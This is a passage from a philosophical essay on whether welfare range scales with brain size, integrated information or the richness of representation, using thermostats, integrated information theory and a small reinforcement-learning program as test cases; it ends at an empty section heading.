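Bostrom's own view doesn't give the containment argument much support either. He thinks a single logic gate is "far too simple" to produce experience, so duplicating gates one at a time creates no new minds. On his view, a second stream of experience begins only when an insulated stretch of circuitry is large enough that it would have produced experience by itself. Circuits in a brain aren't insulated from each other, but they do different jobs with different inputs, which the two halves of an uncut wire can't do. His reason for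 finding only one mind in the uncut computer therefore doesn't show whether a brain contains several.

Bostrom also considers insulation that lets signals through at random, and computers with unreliable parts. Since reliability comes in degrees, he argues that the number of minds can too, so that a machine might have 0.85 of a mind. Its experience would feel no fainter than a whole mind's, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one subject feels it than when two do. These fractions depend on how reliably a system runs its program, and thermostats are very reliable, so the argument doesn't reduce them to a small fraction of a mind.

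### The study of conscious subsystems

In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules examined whether the "conscious subsystems hypothesis" should affect how people divide money between humans and animals. The hypothesis is that brains contain conscious states that the person or animal as a whole has no access to. They derive it from two premises: some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone, and anything that would be conscious alone is still conscious as part of a larger conscious system.

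Global workspace theory provides one reason to accept the first premise. In this theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts its content to many subsystems. St. Jules had pointed out that a part of the brain can also broadcast content to its own smaller parts. Unless reaching the whole brain is special, this local broadcast should produce consciousness too.

Even small credences in these premises can greatly increase the number of conscious subjects we should expect in a human brain. Suppose there is one conscious system for every 220 million neurons, the number in a chicken. A human brain would then contain about 400. Someone who gives each premise a 20 per cent chance should expect a human brain to contain 0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 conscious subjects, or about 17. If the subsystems need only 10,000 neurons, a human brain has room for 8.6 million of them. With a 5 per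 cent credence in each premise and another 5 per cent in subsystems of that size, the expected number is about 1,076.

Fischer and colleagues advise against acting on these numbers. Animals would have conscious subsystems too, so the ratio between a human and a chicken never rises above about 400. The funder Open Philanthropy once estimated that campaigns for chickens do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a human's. Dividing that figure by 400 would still leave the chicken campaigns ahead. The theories that support conscious subsystems also make it more likely that very small animals are sentient. A theory that implies minds in small parts of a brain would probably imply them in mites too, and an average human body carries around two million mites, which together have about one per cent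 as many neurons as the brain.

They also think the hypothesis is very unlikely. Most scientific theories of consciousness identify brain processes that go along with people's reports of experience. Even if such a theory is well supported in whole human brains, it doesn't follow that the same process produces experience in something that can't report any. Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does, and on standard versions a state is conscious only if it has the right relations to the senses, to behaviour and to other mental states. A fruit fly's brain evolved to run a whole fly, while a piece of human brain with as many neurons evolved to do a small part of a much larger job. Similarly, a human brain has as many neurons as 285 million nematodes, but 302 neurons in the visual cortex don't run a whole animal as a nematode's 302 neurons do.

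This objection weakens the containment argument more than it weakens the case that a thermostat is sentient. A thermostat has its own sensor and output, so someone could hold that it is sentient because it controls something in the world, but deny that a similar circuit deep inside a brain is sentient. In the formula, q could be small even if p is not.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the subsystems' consciousness may not include anything that feels good or bad. If it does, their feelings may be largely unrelated to the person's, so nobody could tell whether relieving a person's pain helps or harms the subsystems. And if their feelings do match the person's, the 8.6 million subsystems would together have most of the welfare in a human brain unless each felt less than about one 8.6-millionth as much as the person. Fischer and colleagues know of no theory that would support so large a difference.

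They end by cautioning more generally that someone could just as easily propose that small brains have the most intense feelings, since small brains have nothing to moderate those feelings with. When credences are this low and this easily changed, they recommend more research and little or no spending based on the hypothesis.

### Larger experiences rather than more of them

The economist Philip Trammell thinks a larger brain can contain more welfare even if it has only one mind. He argues that experiences differ in size as well as intensity. A person who gains sight in a blind eye sees everything they saw before and more, and the things they already saw don't shrink to make room. Trammell extends this from the visual field to everything a subject experiences at one moment, including sounds and bodily sensations. For example, someone who has recently lost an arm and feels no phantom limb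 has a smaller field of bodily sensation than before.

Pain can spread over more or less of this field. Two aching arms are worse than one, even if neither hurts more than the single arm did. Trammell suggests that the welfare in an experience is something like the sum of how good or bad each part of it feels. A fly and a human could then feel equally intense pain, but the human would have a much larger welfare range because more of the human's experience can hurt. Behaviour such as signs of something like depression in fruit flies may show what kinds of feeling a fly has, but it doesn't show how large the fly's experiences are.

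Trammell disagrees with Bob Fischer about patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Both accept that each half then has its own stream of experience, though this is disputed. As Trammell describes it, Fischer thinks each half can feel almost as much as the whole could, so putting such a patient in an ice bath might be 1.98 times as bad as putting in someone with an intact brain. Trammell puts it at 0.99, because each stream feels only half the body. He finds it suspicious that cutting a brain in two could create so much extra value. If we kept dividing the brain into smaller animals, we would end up with dead neurons and no value, so he thinks it simpler to suppose that value falls from the first cut. This would make welfare grow faster than the number of neurons.

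That last step is doubtful, because some things increase when we divide them and then disappear when we divide them further. A gardener can turn one plant into ten by taking cuttings, but chopping it into tiny pieces kills it. In a thought experiment from Tomasik that points the other way, a mad scientist moves half of your brain into another body, and both halves adapt until two people are living separate lives. Most of us would probably have more concern for the two people together than we had for the original person.

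The example of the aching arms makes a good case that the size of an experience matters, at least for pain that has a location. But size needn't grow with the number of neurons, because extra neurons can make a visual field sharper without making it wider. Trammell distinguishes sharpness from width and counts only width as size. He doesn't offer a way to measure width across species, so his argument gives a reason to expect welfare range to increase with brain size, but doesn't yet give an exponent for that increase.

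### How assumptions about parts set the scaling law

*On Moral Scaling Laws* lists ways in which moral importance could grow with a mind's complexity, and shows how much depends on what we count as a part. The essay assumes that consciousness is a matter of computation and that only good and bad experiences matter morally. It doesn't argue that any of the laws is true.

If only the whole brain has experience and size adds nothing, the law is constant, with an exponent of 0. If each small unit contributes separately, as the columns of cells that repeat across the cortex might, the law is linear, with an exponent of 1. If experience comes from interactions between two kinds of unit, and every pairing contributes, then doubling both kinds gives four times as many pairings and the exponent is 2. For interactions among three kinds, it is 3. Growth can be slower than linear if the units interfere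 with each other. For example, if a brain has four times as many units but each is active half as often, the total only doubles, which gives an exponent of 0.5.

The number of minds in a brain can grow exponentially with its size if minds can overlap. A child can lose a whole hemisphere of the brain to surgery and still be conscious, so either hemisphere could probably support a mind alone. *On Moral Scaling Laws* describes a thought experiment in which surgeons separate the two hemispheres very slowly. If two minds appear only when the last nerve fibre is cut, then reconnecting that fibre would merge them again, and it is hard to see why an equally thin link between two people wouldn't merge them too. If two minds appear earlier, they appear at some arbitrary point. One way to avoid both results is to say that each hemisphere was already a mind while it was part of the whole. But then the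 brain minus any one square millimetre of cortex was also already a mind, so a single brain would contain many overlapping minds.

The table gives the number of contributors in three small brains. In each pairing, half the units are of one kind and half are of the other.

| What contributes experience | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole brain only | 1 | 1 | 1 | Constant |
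| Each unit | 4 | 8 | 16 | Linear |
| Each pairing of two kinds of unit | 4 | 16 | 64 | Square |
| Every possible group of units | 15 | 255 | 65,535 | Exponential |

The last row uses a loose rule that counts even single units and scattered groups as minds. A stricter rule still gives enormous numbers. If a brain of 100 units stays conscious after losing any three or fewer of them, it contains 166,751 overlapping systems that would each be conscious alone. A brain of 200 units that can lose the same 3 per cent contains about 85 billion, so doubling the brain's size multiplies the count by about half a million.

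Exponential growth would stop simple systems from dominating. If every group of units counts equally, a brain of just 100 units has about as much weight as 10³⁰ one-unit thermostats. But each additional unit then doubles a brain's weight, so people with slightly larger brains would matter astronomically more than others. Giant minds could also outweigh all of humanity. According to the essay, the growth would disappear if the average weight of a group fell as fast as the number of groups rose.

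It seems more likely that the exponential count includes the same experience many times. A cloud has no sharp edge, so countless slightly different collections of droplets could each qualify as the cloud, but we still count only one cloud. A brain and the same brain without one neuron overlap in much the same way.

The philosopher Luke Roelofs, commenting on the conscious subsystems study, saw no good reason for its assumption that subsystems don't overlap. He said the two hemispheres are the most promising case of conscious subsystems, because people who have lost one can report that they are conscious. But the remaining hemisphere produces that report together with the midbrain, so if each side has a mind, the two minds share the midbrain. He suspected that if minds can overlap, there may be no definite number of them.

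One of the study's authors agreed that some overlap is probably acceptable. He suggested letting neurons belong to several subsystems but using each neuron to distinguish only one subsystem from the others. Under such a rule, the number of subsystems grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. He admitted that the choice of rule is partly moral, and that he disliked the alternatives partly because they would make some humans count for far more than others.

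### Why a large brain may not be many small ones

Tomasik takes the case for counting subsystems seriously but doubts that a big brain is just a collection of little ones. A small brain is a complete unit, while the parts of a large brain specialise. If consciousness arises when signals travel in a loop, a large brain might have one big loop, perhaps with some smaller ones attached, where a small brain has one small loop. A brain a thousand times as large probably wouldn't have a thousand times as many loops.

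The parts of a larger mind also don't all suffer when the whole does. Tomasik imagines a rat whose brain contains a thousand subroutines, each comparable to an insect's brain. If the rat hurts itself, its high-level systems respond with suffering, but many of the subroutines keep passing along information as before. An injured insect has only one such system, which responds to the injury.

Tomasik makes the same point with numbers. He treats a human brain of about 10¹¹ neurons as one million "insects" of 10⁵ neurons each. At any moment some of them signal danger while others suppress the signal, so he supposes that 100,000 are suffering on average and that a punch in the face raises the number to 200,000. The punch makes only 100,000 more of the million "insects" suffer. Since 100,000 is a million raised to the power of 5/6, Tomasik suggests that the suffering from an injury grows less than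 proportionally with brain size.

Tomasik's figures, which he calls contrived, don't establish an exponent of 5/6. That exponent requires the share of "insects" affected by a punch to shrink as brains get larger, and one example can't show whether it does. If the share were always a tenth, a brain ten times as large would have ten times as many new sufferers. Growth would then be linear, and every total would be a tenth of what we would get by counting all the parts.

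The example illustrates a useful distinction between harming a mind and creating one. Suppose a real insect suffers for one minute out of ten. Over the same ten minutes, the human brain with its 100,000 sufferers accumulates a million "insect"-minutes of suffering. The brain counts for a million insects when measured by everything that happens in its lifetime, even though a punch affects only a tenth of its parts.

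It also weakens the claim that a brain's welfare range is at least the sum of its parts' ranges. The claim holds only if all the parts can be at their worst at the same time and at their best at the same time. If some parts always do well when others do badly, as they might when one circuit suppresses another, the range of the whole is smaller than the sum.

Tomasik says he would care more about an insect than about a piece of human brain with the same number of neurons, because the insect can do more by itself. By the same reasoning, a thermostat on a wall would have more weight than a similar circuit in a brain, so it would take fewer thermostats to outweigh a person than there are such circuits in the person's brain.

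## The view that welfare grows with integration

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since 2004, provides a rule for counting the overlapping minds that a brain might contain, though no such rule is agreed. The theory assigns a physical system a number, Φ (phi), which measures how far its causal structure exceeds that of its parts taken separately, and treats this number as the system's quantity of consciousness. If the welfare range grew with Φ, it might grow with the system's size much faster than any power law.

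### How the theory measures integration

Tononi compares a photodiode, a simple light sensor, with a person looking into the same dark room. Both register that it is dark, but the photodiode rules out only one alternative, while the person's experience rules out a vast number. Information alone can't explain the difference in consciousness, because a camera chip with millions of photodiodes also has an enormous number of possible states. Tononi's answer is that the photodiodes in a camera don't affect each other, so cutting the chip into individual photodiodes wouldn't change how each one responds to light.

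Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, turn this idea into a calculation. The basic step is to cut some of the connections in a system, replace the signals they carried with random noise, and measure how much less firmly the present state fixes the next one:

φ = p × log₂(p ÷ p_cut)

Here p is the probability that the intact system goes from its present state to a given next state, and p_cut is the same probability after the cut. If the cut makes no difference, p equals p_cut and φ is 0.

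The simplest integrated system has two units, A and B, each either on or off. At each time step, each unit copies the other's previous state. Suppose both are on.

1. The intact pair will certainly both be on at the next tick, so p is 1.
2. If noise replaces the signal from B to A, then A is on only half the time. p_cut is 1/2 and the loss is log₂ 2 = 1.
3. If noise replaces both signals, p_cut is 1/4 and the loss is log₂ 4 = 2.
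4. The theory looks for the system's weakest point, so it divides each loss by the largest loss that such a cut could cause, which is the number of connections cut. Both cuts then score 1. In a tie, the theory uses the cut with the larger loss, which is 2.
5. The same calculation for the pair's past instead of its future also gives 2. If the two results differed, the theory would take the smaller.

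The result, 2, is the system integrated information, φₛ, which measures how far the pair exists as one thing. A different quantity, Φ, adds up the causal structure inside the system. Because A is on, B must have been on and will be on again. This link between a cause and an effect is a "distinction", and it is worth 1. B has a matching distinction about A. The pair does nothing beyond what A and B do separately, so it adds no third distinction. The theory also counts "relations", which are overlaps among causes and effects. Each distinction here has its cause and effect in the same unit and the same state, which gives one relation worth 1. The two distinctions and two relations add up to a Φ of 4.

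Now suppose that A is a photodiode that switches on a lamp, B, and that B sends no signal back. Replacing the missing signal from B to A with noise changes nothing, so φₛ is 0. The same is true of any system whose signals only run forward. In a simple thermostat, the signal goes from sensor to switch and returns only through the heater and the air in the room. These are outside the thermostat, and IIT counts only influences within a system, so the thermostat would score 0 as a whole, although small parts of it might not.

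### The exclusion rule

Many overlapping sets of units can have a φₛ above 0. According to IIT, the set with the highest value is conscious and the sets that overlap it are not. The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives an example with three units. One pair scores 0.17, all three units together score 0.13, and one member of the pair scores 0.04 alone, so only the pair is conscious in this example.

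This rule solves the problem of nearly identical brains, because at most one of them counts. It also undermines the containment argument, which requires that a circuit that is sentient alone stay sentient inside a larger whole. If the whole has a higher φₛ, the circuit has no experience of its own. But *IIT 4.0* suggests that human consciousness depends mainly on a dense lattice of neurons towards the back of the cortex, and that the rest of the brain may break up into many much smaller conscious systems, so the argument could still apply there.

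The rule has the strange consequence that the number of minds in a population would depend on how its members were connected, as well as on how many there were. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* gives the example of people at a workshop who communicate so intensely that the group becomes more integrated than its members. The group would become conscious, and the members would turn into "zombies" with no experience. Similarly, wiring many small conscious devices into a tightly integrated network could replace their minds with a single one.

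### How fast the quantities can grow

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, worked out how large the theory's quantities can be in a system of n units that are each on or off. The limits differ enormously:

| Quantity | Limit | 2 units | 6 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrated information, φₛ | n(n − 1) | 2 | 30 | 90 |
| Total for all distinctions | (n² ÷ 2) × 2ⁿ | 8 | 1,152 | 51,200 |
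| Number of relations | 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 | 7 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 9.0 × 10³⁰⁷ |

φₛ can be no larger than the number of one-way connections that n units can have with each other. The number of distinctions can grow much faster, because any group of units may have one, and n units form 2ⁿ − 1 groups. Any set of distinctions may form a relation, so the number of possible relations grows exponentially with the number of groups. Φ is the sum of the values of all the distinctions and relations, and its upper limit grows roughly as n² × 2^(2ⁿ).

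The claim that integration "grows exponentially" is therefore true of only some of these quantities. If the welfare range were proportional to φₛ, it could grow no faster than the square of the number of units. If neurons have the same number of connections each in large brains as in small ones, it could grow only in proportion to the number of units.

Exponential growth would be enough to stop simple systems from dominating in almost any example. Suppose a system's weight doubled with every ten units. A system of 1,000 units would then outweigh about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, one-unit systems. It would outweigh only a million of them if weight grew with the square of the number of units, and a thousand if it grew in proportion. Adding more simple systems would not easily change the result, because 100 more units in the larger system would offset a thousandfold increase in their number. No measurement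 supports this rate of doubling. It is far below the limit on Φ, but an actual system could grow more slowly still.

Under IIT, welfare may have to grow this fast to keep simple minds from dominating, because the theory implies that they are as numerous as they could be. According to *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), IIT implies that conscious systems fill all of space and time without gaps, although most of them have almost no content. If there were one such mind for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, a single system of about 2,700 units would still outweigh them all under the illustrative law.

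In 2025, critics writing under the name IIT-Concerned objected to the theory's implication that consciousness is nearly everywhere. Barrett and colleagues reply that most explanations of consciousness seem implausible when examined closely. They suggest that readers who dislike this implication could call the smallest cases "proto-consciousness" and keep "consciousness" for structures complex enough to compare, at least minimally, with a human's waking experience. They think this might ease worries about giving moral status to too many things. But a new name doesn't remove any welfare from the total. Excluding the smallest systems would require a reason to think that nothing feels good or bad to them.

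The illustrative law is also far stronger than the reply requires. It would make a dog's welfare negligible compared with a human's, and it would give people with slightly larger brains far more weight than others, as counting overlapping subsystems would.

### Why the limits don't give a scaling law

An upper limit shows how much growth is mathematically possible, but real systems may fall far short of it. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi proved that in any system of more than one unit, the distinctions cannot all reach their maximum at the same time. Integrated information is what a group adds to its parts, so if the parts already do everything they could, the group adds nothing. In the pair of copying units, for example, each unit's distinction is as large as it can be, and the two units together have no distinction.

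Exponential growth is still possible in small, specially designed networks. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi built networks of four to eight units in which the total for all distinctions came close to a limit that grows almost exactly as 2ⁿ. They designed each network for one particular state, and it might score much lower in another state. They found that regular, densely connected grids are the best candidates for a high Φ, and that randomly connected systems cannot reach very large values.

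The way units are connected can affect Φ more than their number does. The published *IIT 4.0* compares two networks of six units each. In one, every unit copies its neighbour around a ring, and Φ is 7.65. In the other, a lattice, the units have different functions and partly overlapping inputs and outputs. The lattice has 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452.

The number of units alone does little to determine Φ. Starting from the pair of copying units, whose Φ is 4, going from two units to six corresponds to an exponent of about 0.6 for the ring and 7.2 for the lattice. The comparison is rough because the six-unit networks include some random noise and the pair does not. But a noise-free ring would score only slightly higher, so most of the gap between the two exponents comes from the wiring. A defender of this view therefore needs to know how brains are wired,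 and whether larger brains form larger integrated systems or just more small ones.

Nobody can yet calculate Φ for a brain, and nobody has calculated it for any other real physical system. The published examples are idealised networks of a few units that all update at the same time. Barrett and colleagues explain that the theory's formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present one. At the levels of detail scientists usually use to model brains, the next state also depends on earlier states, so the formulas give no definite answer.

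Researchers do use simpler measures inspired by the theory. The most successful involves stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and recording how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The response is reliably less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking people, and doctors use the measure to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues consider this encouraging for IIT but note that it also fits other theories. They call the measure a proxy for Φ rather than an approximation, in the way that a country's economic output is a proxy for its standard of living. The measure helps to show whether a human brain is conscious, but not how much more a human can feel than a worm.

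### Aaronson's grid

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that integrated information theory gives absurdly high scores to simple machines. He objected in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that integration may be necessary for consciousness but is not enough for it. *Giulio Tononi and Me* gives the example of a circuit that decodes an error-correcting code of the kind used on CDs. If the circuit were large enough, the theory would apparently give it vastly more consciousness than a human.

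An even simpler case is a square grid of XOR gates, each of which combines signals from its neighbours and outputs 1 if its inputs differ. If every gate starts at 0, every gate stays at 0. Pruss (2024) notes in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* that, in Aaronson's simplified version of the theory, such a grid can still have integrated information proportional to the square root of the number of gates. The grid's width grows at the same rate, and so does the number of connections that a straight cut down the middle would sever. If a brain's score is finite, a large enough grid will exceed it.

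If welfare followed this score, the grid would matter more than a person. Because the score grows with the square root of the number of gates, many small grids would also outweigh one large grid made of the same number of parts, which is the problem the reply was supposed to solve. For example, four separate grids with a quarter of the gates each would each have half the original grid's score, for a total of twice that score.

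Tononi replied with a 14-page defence, *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)*, in which he accepted that the grid is conscious. Aaronson, in *Integrated Information Theory*, later described this as "biting the bullet with mustard". Tononi's position has some basis in IIT, which links the feeling of space to grid-like connections because neighbouring groups of units in a grid overlap in the same pattern as regions of a visual field. On this account, an inactive grid would have something like the experience of empty space. Someone who trusts the theory because of its success with human brains might accept this result, just as people accept strange predictions from physics. But there is no independent evidence that the grid experiences anything.

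Barrett and colleagues reply instead that a high Φ does not simply mean more consciousness. They suggest describing a system's consciousness over time by several measures: its average Φ, how much its contents change, and how complex their structure is. An inactive grid would score highly only on average Φ. However large the grid became, its contents would never change and its experience would be an empty space.

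This makes the grid less of a problem for the theory, but it also removes the single number that a scaling law for welfare would have used. It is unclear which of the other measures could replace it. Change over time seems a poor guide to welfare, because an unvarying pain can be at least as bad as one that comes and goes. Structural complexity may be better, but it measures how rich an experience is rather than how integrated it is.

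### Programs on ordinary computers

In IIT, a machine's integration depends on how its physical parts affect each other, so the software it runs makes little difference. *IIT 4.0* illustrates this with three small circuits that each count eight coins before opening a tollbooth gate. All three go through equivalent sequences of states, but one has a Φ of 21.01, another has a Φ of 3.64, and the third isn't integrated and breaks into three smaller systems.

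Ordinary computers break up in the same way, according to Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, and each of the resulting small systems has a trivial Φ. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch concluded that a digital computer would experience almost nothing, even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain. IIT doesn't require living tissue for consciousness, though. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as a human.

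*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) attributes the verdict on computers to some of the theory's proponents and notes that David Chalmers has publicly asked why the standard design of computer could not be conscious on this theory. The verdict depends on the claim that bottlenecks and weak links divide a computer into small pieces. The rule that purely forward-running systems score 0 can't support it, because computers contain feedback.

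If the claim is right, minimal learning programs would not dominate moral decisions however many of them people ran. A million copies of a program on one chip would add no new physical connections, so they would create no minds beyond the tiny ones that the chip's parts already have. An extremely capable AI system on the same chip would also have almost no moral weight, while a small program built directly into a highly integrated circuit could have a great deal. The theory therefore supports the conclusion that simple programs feel little, but not the usual argument that they feel little because simple minds have less capacity to feel.

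### Whether more integration means more pleasure or pain

A high Φ may not make an experience any better or worse for the one who has it. In *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* (2015), Adam Pautz asks what it would mean for a grid with ten times your Φ to have ten times your "amount" of consciousness. It doesn't mean that the grid has ten times as many experiences, or that they are ten times as intense. Without a clear meaning for "amount", it is hard to say why ten times as much consciousness should allow ten times as much suffering.

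Albantakis and colleagues list mood, a sense of self and the feeling of time passing among the features that experiences often have but can lack, so they don't think every experience has to feel good or bad. A system could therefore have a very high Φ and a welfare range of zero. Looking at a blank wall could involve a large, highly structured experience of space without any pleasure or pain. A toothache in the dark could be terrible even if the experience contained little else. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to see how IIT could capture the capacity for suffering at all.

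Supporters of IIT could try to fill this gap the way they have approached space and time. They explain the feeling of space by grid-like connections and the flow of time by one-way chains, and work on colour is under way. If someone found the structure that corresponds to pain, a brain's welfare range might depend on how large that structure could become. A simpler brain might then be able to form a larger pain structure than a brain with an enormous Φ.

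If growth were exponential, a large system could outweigh vast numbers of simple ones even if very little of its weight came from good and bad feelings. Under the illustrative law, if only a billionth of the 1,000-unit system's weight came from such feelings, it would still outweigh about 10²¹ simple systems whose weight came entirely from them. But this assumes that the part that can feel good or bad stays a fixed share of the whole. If that part grew only in proportion to the number of units, so would the welfare range, even if the rest of the structure grew exponentially.

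## The view that welfare grows with richness of representation

A mind that can distinguish many degrees of better and worse seems able to feel more than one that can distinguish only two. On this view, a being's welfare range depends on how many steps lie between the worst and best states it can represent. More neurons or more integration would matter only if they let a mind make finer distinctions. Steps also seem easier to count in a machine than neurons, because an engineer can look up how many states a thermostat has.

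### The smallest difference a being can notice

Psychologists call the smallest change a person can reliably detect a just-noticeable difference. In an experiment with weights, for example, "reliably" usually means picking the heavier of two similar weights at least 75 per cent of the time. Preferences have a similar limit. Ng's *Welfare economics* gives the example of someone who prefers two spoons of sugar in their coffee to one and a half but can't taste the difference between 2 and 1.9999. They may notice a drop from 2 to 1.9 without noticing a drop from 2 to 1.95 or from 1.95 to 1.9.

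In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed that utilitarians measure all pleasure in units of the smallest noticeable increase. He treated these increases as equal, whoever has them and whatever the pleasure. For him, an hour of one person's pleasure is therefore worth as much as an hour of a lesser pleasure for n people if the greater pleasure is n times as many noticeable increases above zero.

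Edgeworth thought that nobody could prove this principle. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive a version of it from an assumption about what society should prefer. In their model, a person prefers one outcome to another only if the difference in utility exceeds that person's threshold, δ. Multiplying someone's utilities and threshold by the same number describes exactly the same preferences, so a utility of 50 means nothing until we know how many thresholds it contains. Argenziano and Gilboa assume that if only one person's situation changes, society should prefer the change if and only if that person does. A change too small for the person to notice is then too small for society to care about. It follows that society should add up everyone's utility, measured in thresholds:

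W = u₁ ÷ δ₁ + u₂ ÷ δ₂ + … + uₙ ÷ δₙ

They summarise the assumption as "one person, one jnd" and argue that it fits common moral judgements. For example, a disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres between the car and the door, while another driver notices no difference, so a parking space near the door is worth more just noticeable differences (jnds) to the disabled driver.

This result makes one person's step equal to another's, but it doesn't show how many steps anyone has. Argenziano and Gilboa assume that everyone can always become noticeably better or worse off, so nobody in their model has a best or worst state. The model is also about people choosing between goods, so applying it to a thermostat requires the further assumption that a step between two states of a machine is worth as much as a step in a person's pleasure.

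Argenziano and Gilboa describe a case in which the rule seems unfair even among humans. A connoisseur notices many steps between a fine wine and a cheap one, and a layperson notices few, so the rule gives the fine wine to the connoisseur. They think this seems wrong because the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine. When they include the future in the model, the rule can favour giving the layperson some fine wine now. But this wouldn't help a person who can't learn to notice more.

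Edgeworth ranked people by their capacity for pleasure. In *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, Baccini (2025) reports that Edgeworth tied this capacity to a being's place in evolution and denied that Mr Pongo, a famous gorilla, should "count for one". Edgeworth applied the same reasoning to human races, sexes and classes, and concluded that people with more capacity should receive more. Baccini argues that starting with comparisons between species made unequal treatment of humans look scientific. Edgeworth assumed these differences and didn't measure them, so his rankings are not evidence about anyone's welfare range. But his example points to a problem with the view, which is that if gorillas count for less because they make fewer distinctions, so do humans who make fewer distinctions.

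### Counting a thermostat's steps

Suppose a thermostat has one state for a room that is warm enough and one for a room that is too cold, and the first feels better than the second, so its welfare range is a single step. If a human had 1,000 steps of equal worth, one person would count as much as 1,000 thermostats, and the world's 8 billion people would count as much as 8 × 10¹² thermostats. If the thermostats had only a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient, it would take 8 × 10¹⁸ of them to match humanity in expectation.

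These figures are only illustrative. Nobody knows how many steps a human's welfare range has, and the count would depend on how reliably someone must detect a difference for it to count as noticed. Whatever the number, two-state systems that are certainly sentient outweigh humanity once there are more of them per person than a person has steps. In the earlier example, with ten billion simple systems per human, humanity would outweigh them only if each person had more than ten billion steps, which is far more degrees of better and worse than anyone seems able to tell apart.

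Measuring richness in bits narrows the gap between a person and a thermostat even further. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each answer can halve the possibilities. One bit is enough to identify which of its two states a thermostat is in, and ten are enough to identify which of 1,001 levels a person is at. A person would then weigh only ten times as much as a thermostat, and 8 × 10¹⁰ thermostats would match humanity. To outweigh ten billion thermostats, a person would need more than ten billion bits, and the number of levels this requires is about three billion digits long. Bits are also hard to reconcile with Edgeworth's principle, because doubling the number of steps doubles the distance between best and worst but adds only one bit.

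Humans may have far more than 1,000 states by combining feelings, but their welfare range wouldn't grow in proportion, because it is the distance between the extremes. A person who could feel eleven levels of pain, including none, in each of ten parts of the body would have about 26 billion possible combinations. Many of these are equally bad and differ only in where the pain is, and going from no pain to the worst pain everywhere would take only 100 steps.

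The number of levels may also grow slowly as brains get larger. Suppose a group of neurons signals how bad something is by how many of them fire, and each neuron fires partly at random. With a hundred times as many neurons, the signal is a hundred times as large and the random variation is ten times as large, so the brain can reliably distinguish only ten times as many levels. That gives an exponent of 0.5, or less if the neurons tend to make the same errors. Neurons that worked like the digits of a binary number could represent far more, because each extra one would double the number of levels. Computers store numbers this way, which causes a serious problem for counting levels.

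### A learning program with billions of levels

Imagine a small learning program in a corridor of three squares with food just beyond the third. It keeps a table with one number for each square, which is its estimate of the reward that will follow from there. Every number starts at 0. The program usually moves towards the higher number and sometimes moves at random. After each move, it corrects the number for the square it has just left. *Temporal difference learning* is the name of this method, and *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (2014) describes the rule:

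V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here s is the square the program left, s′ is the square it reached, and r is the reward for the move. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how much the program changes its table. The part in brackets is the temporal difference error, which measures how much better things turned out than the table predicted.

Suppose the food gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1.

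1. The first time the program moves from square 3 to the food, the error is 10 − 0 = 10, so the value of square 3 rises to 1. The run ends and the program starts again at square 1.
2. On the next run, moving from square 2 to square 3 brings no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The value of square 2 rises to 0.09.
3. When the program reaches the food again, the error is 10 − 1 = 9, and the value of square 3 rises to 1.9.

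After many runs the errors are small, the values increase towards the food, and the program goes almost straight to it.

The table contains only three numbers. But if the program stores its reward as an ordinary 32-bit number, which uses only four bytes of memory, the reward can have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different values. If each value counted as a level of feeling, one such program would outweigh more than four million people with 1,000 levels each.

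| System | Levels | Number that match humanity, counting steps | Number that match humanity, counting bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state thermostat | 2 | 8 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Learner with a 32-bit reward | 4.3 × 10⁹ | about 1,900 | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| Learner with a 64-bit reward | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | less than one | 1.25 × 10⁹ |

*Artificial suffering and Pascal's mugging*, an online post, takes this reasoning to its limit. If a program's utility grew with the size of its reward, more memory would let it store a reward with more digits, so utility would grow exponentially with computing power. Running such programs would then be the best thing any altruist could do, a conclusion the post treats as absurd. Someone replied that a programmer could even set the reward to infinity, which Python can represent. They thought the scale of the numbers doesn't matter if it doesn't change what the program does.

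If a programmer multiplies the corridor program's reward by 1,000, every error and every value becomes 1,000 times larger, but square 3 still has a higher value than square 2, so the program makes the same moves. (Some programs choose moves with odds that depend on how far apart the values are, and the programmer would also have to rescale the setting that controls how much those gaps affect the odds.) In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change behaviour either, so rewards of 0 and 10 teach the same behaviour as rewards of −10 and 0. If positive rewards were pleasure and negative rewards were pain, the program with the first set of rewards would feel only pleasure and the program with the second would feel only pain, even though both did the same things.

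So neither the size of the reward nor the number of values it could take determines how much the program could feel. A defender of counting steps might count only the levels that affect behaviour. The corridor program receives only rewards of 0 or 10, so it would have one step of reward however much memory it had. But its errors take many different values, and each changes the table by a different amount. Whether these values count as levels of feeling depends on which part of the program, if any, corresponds to feeling.

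### What such a program might feel

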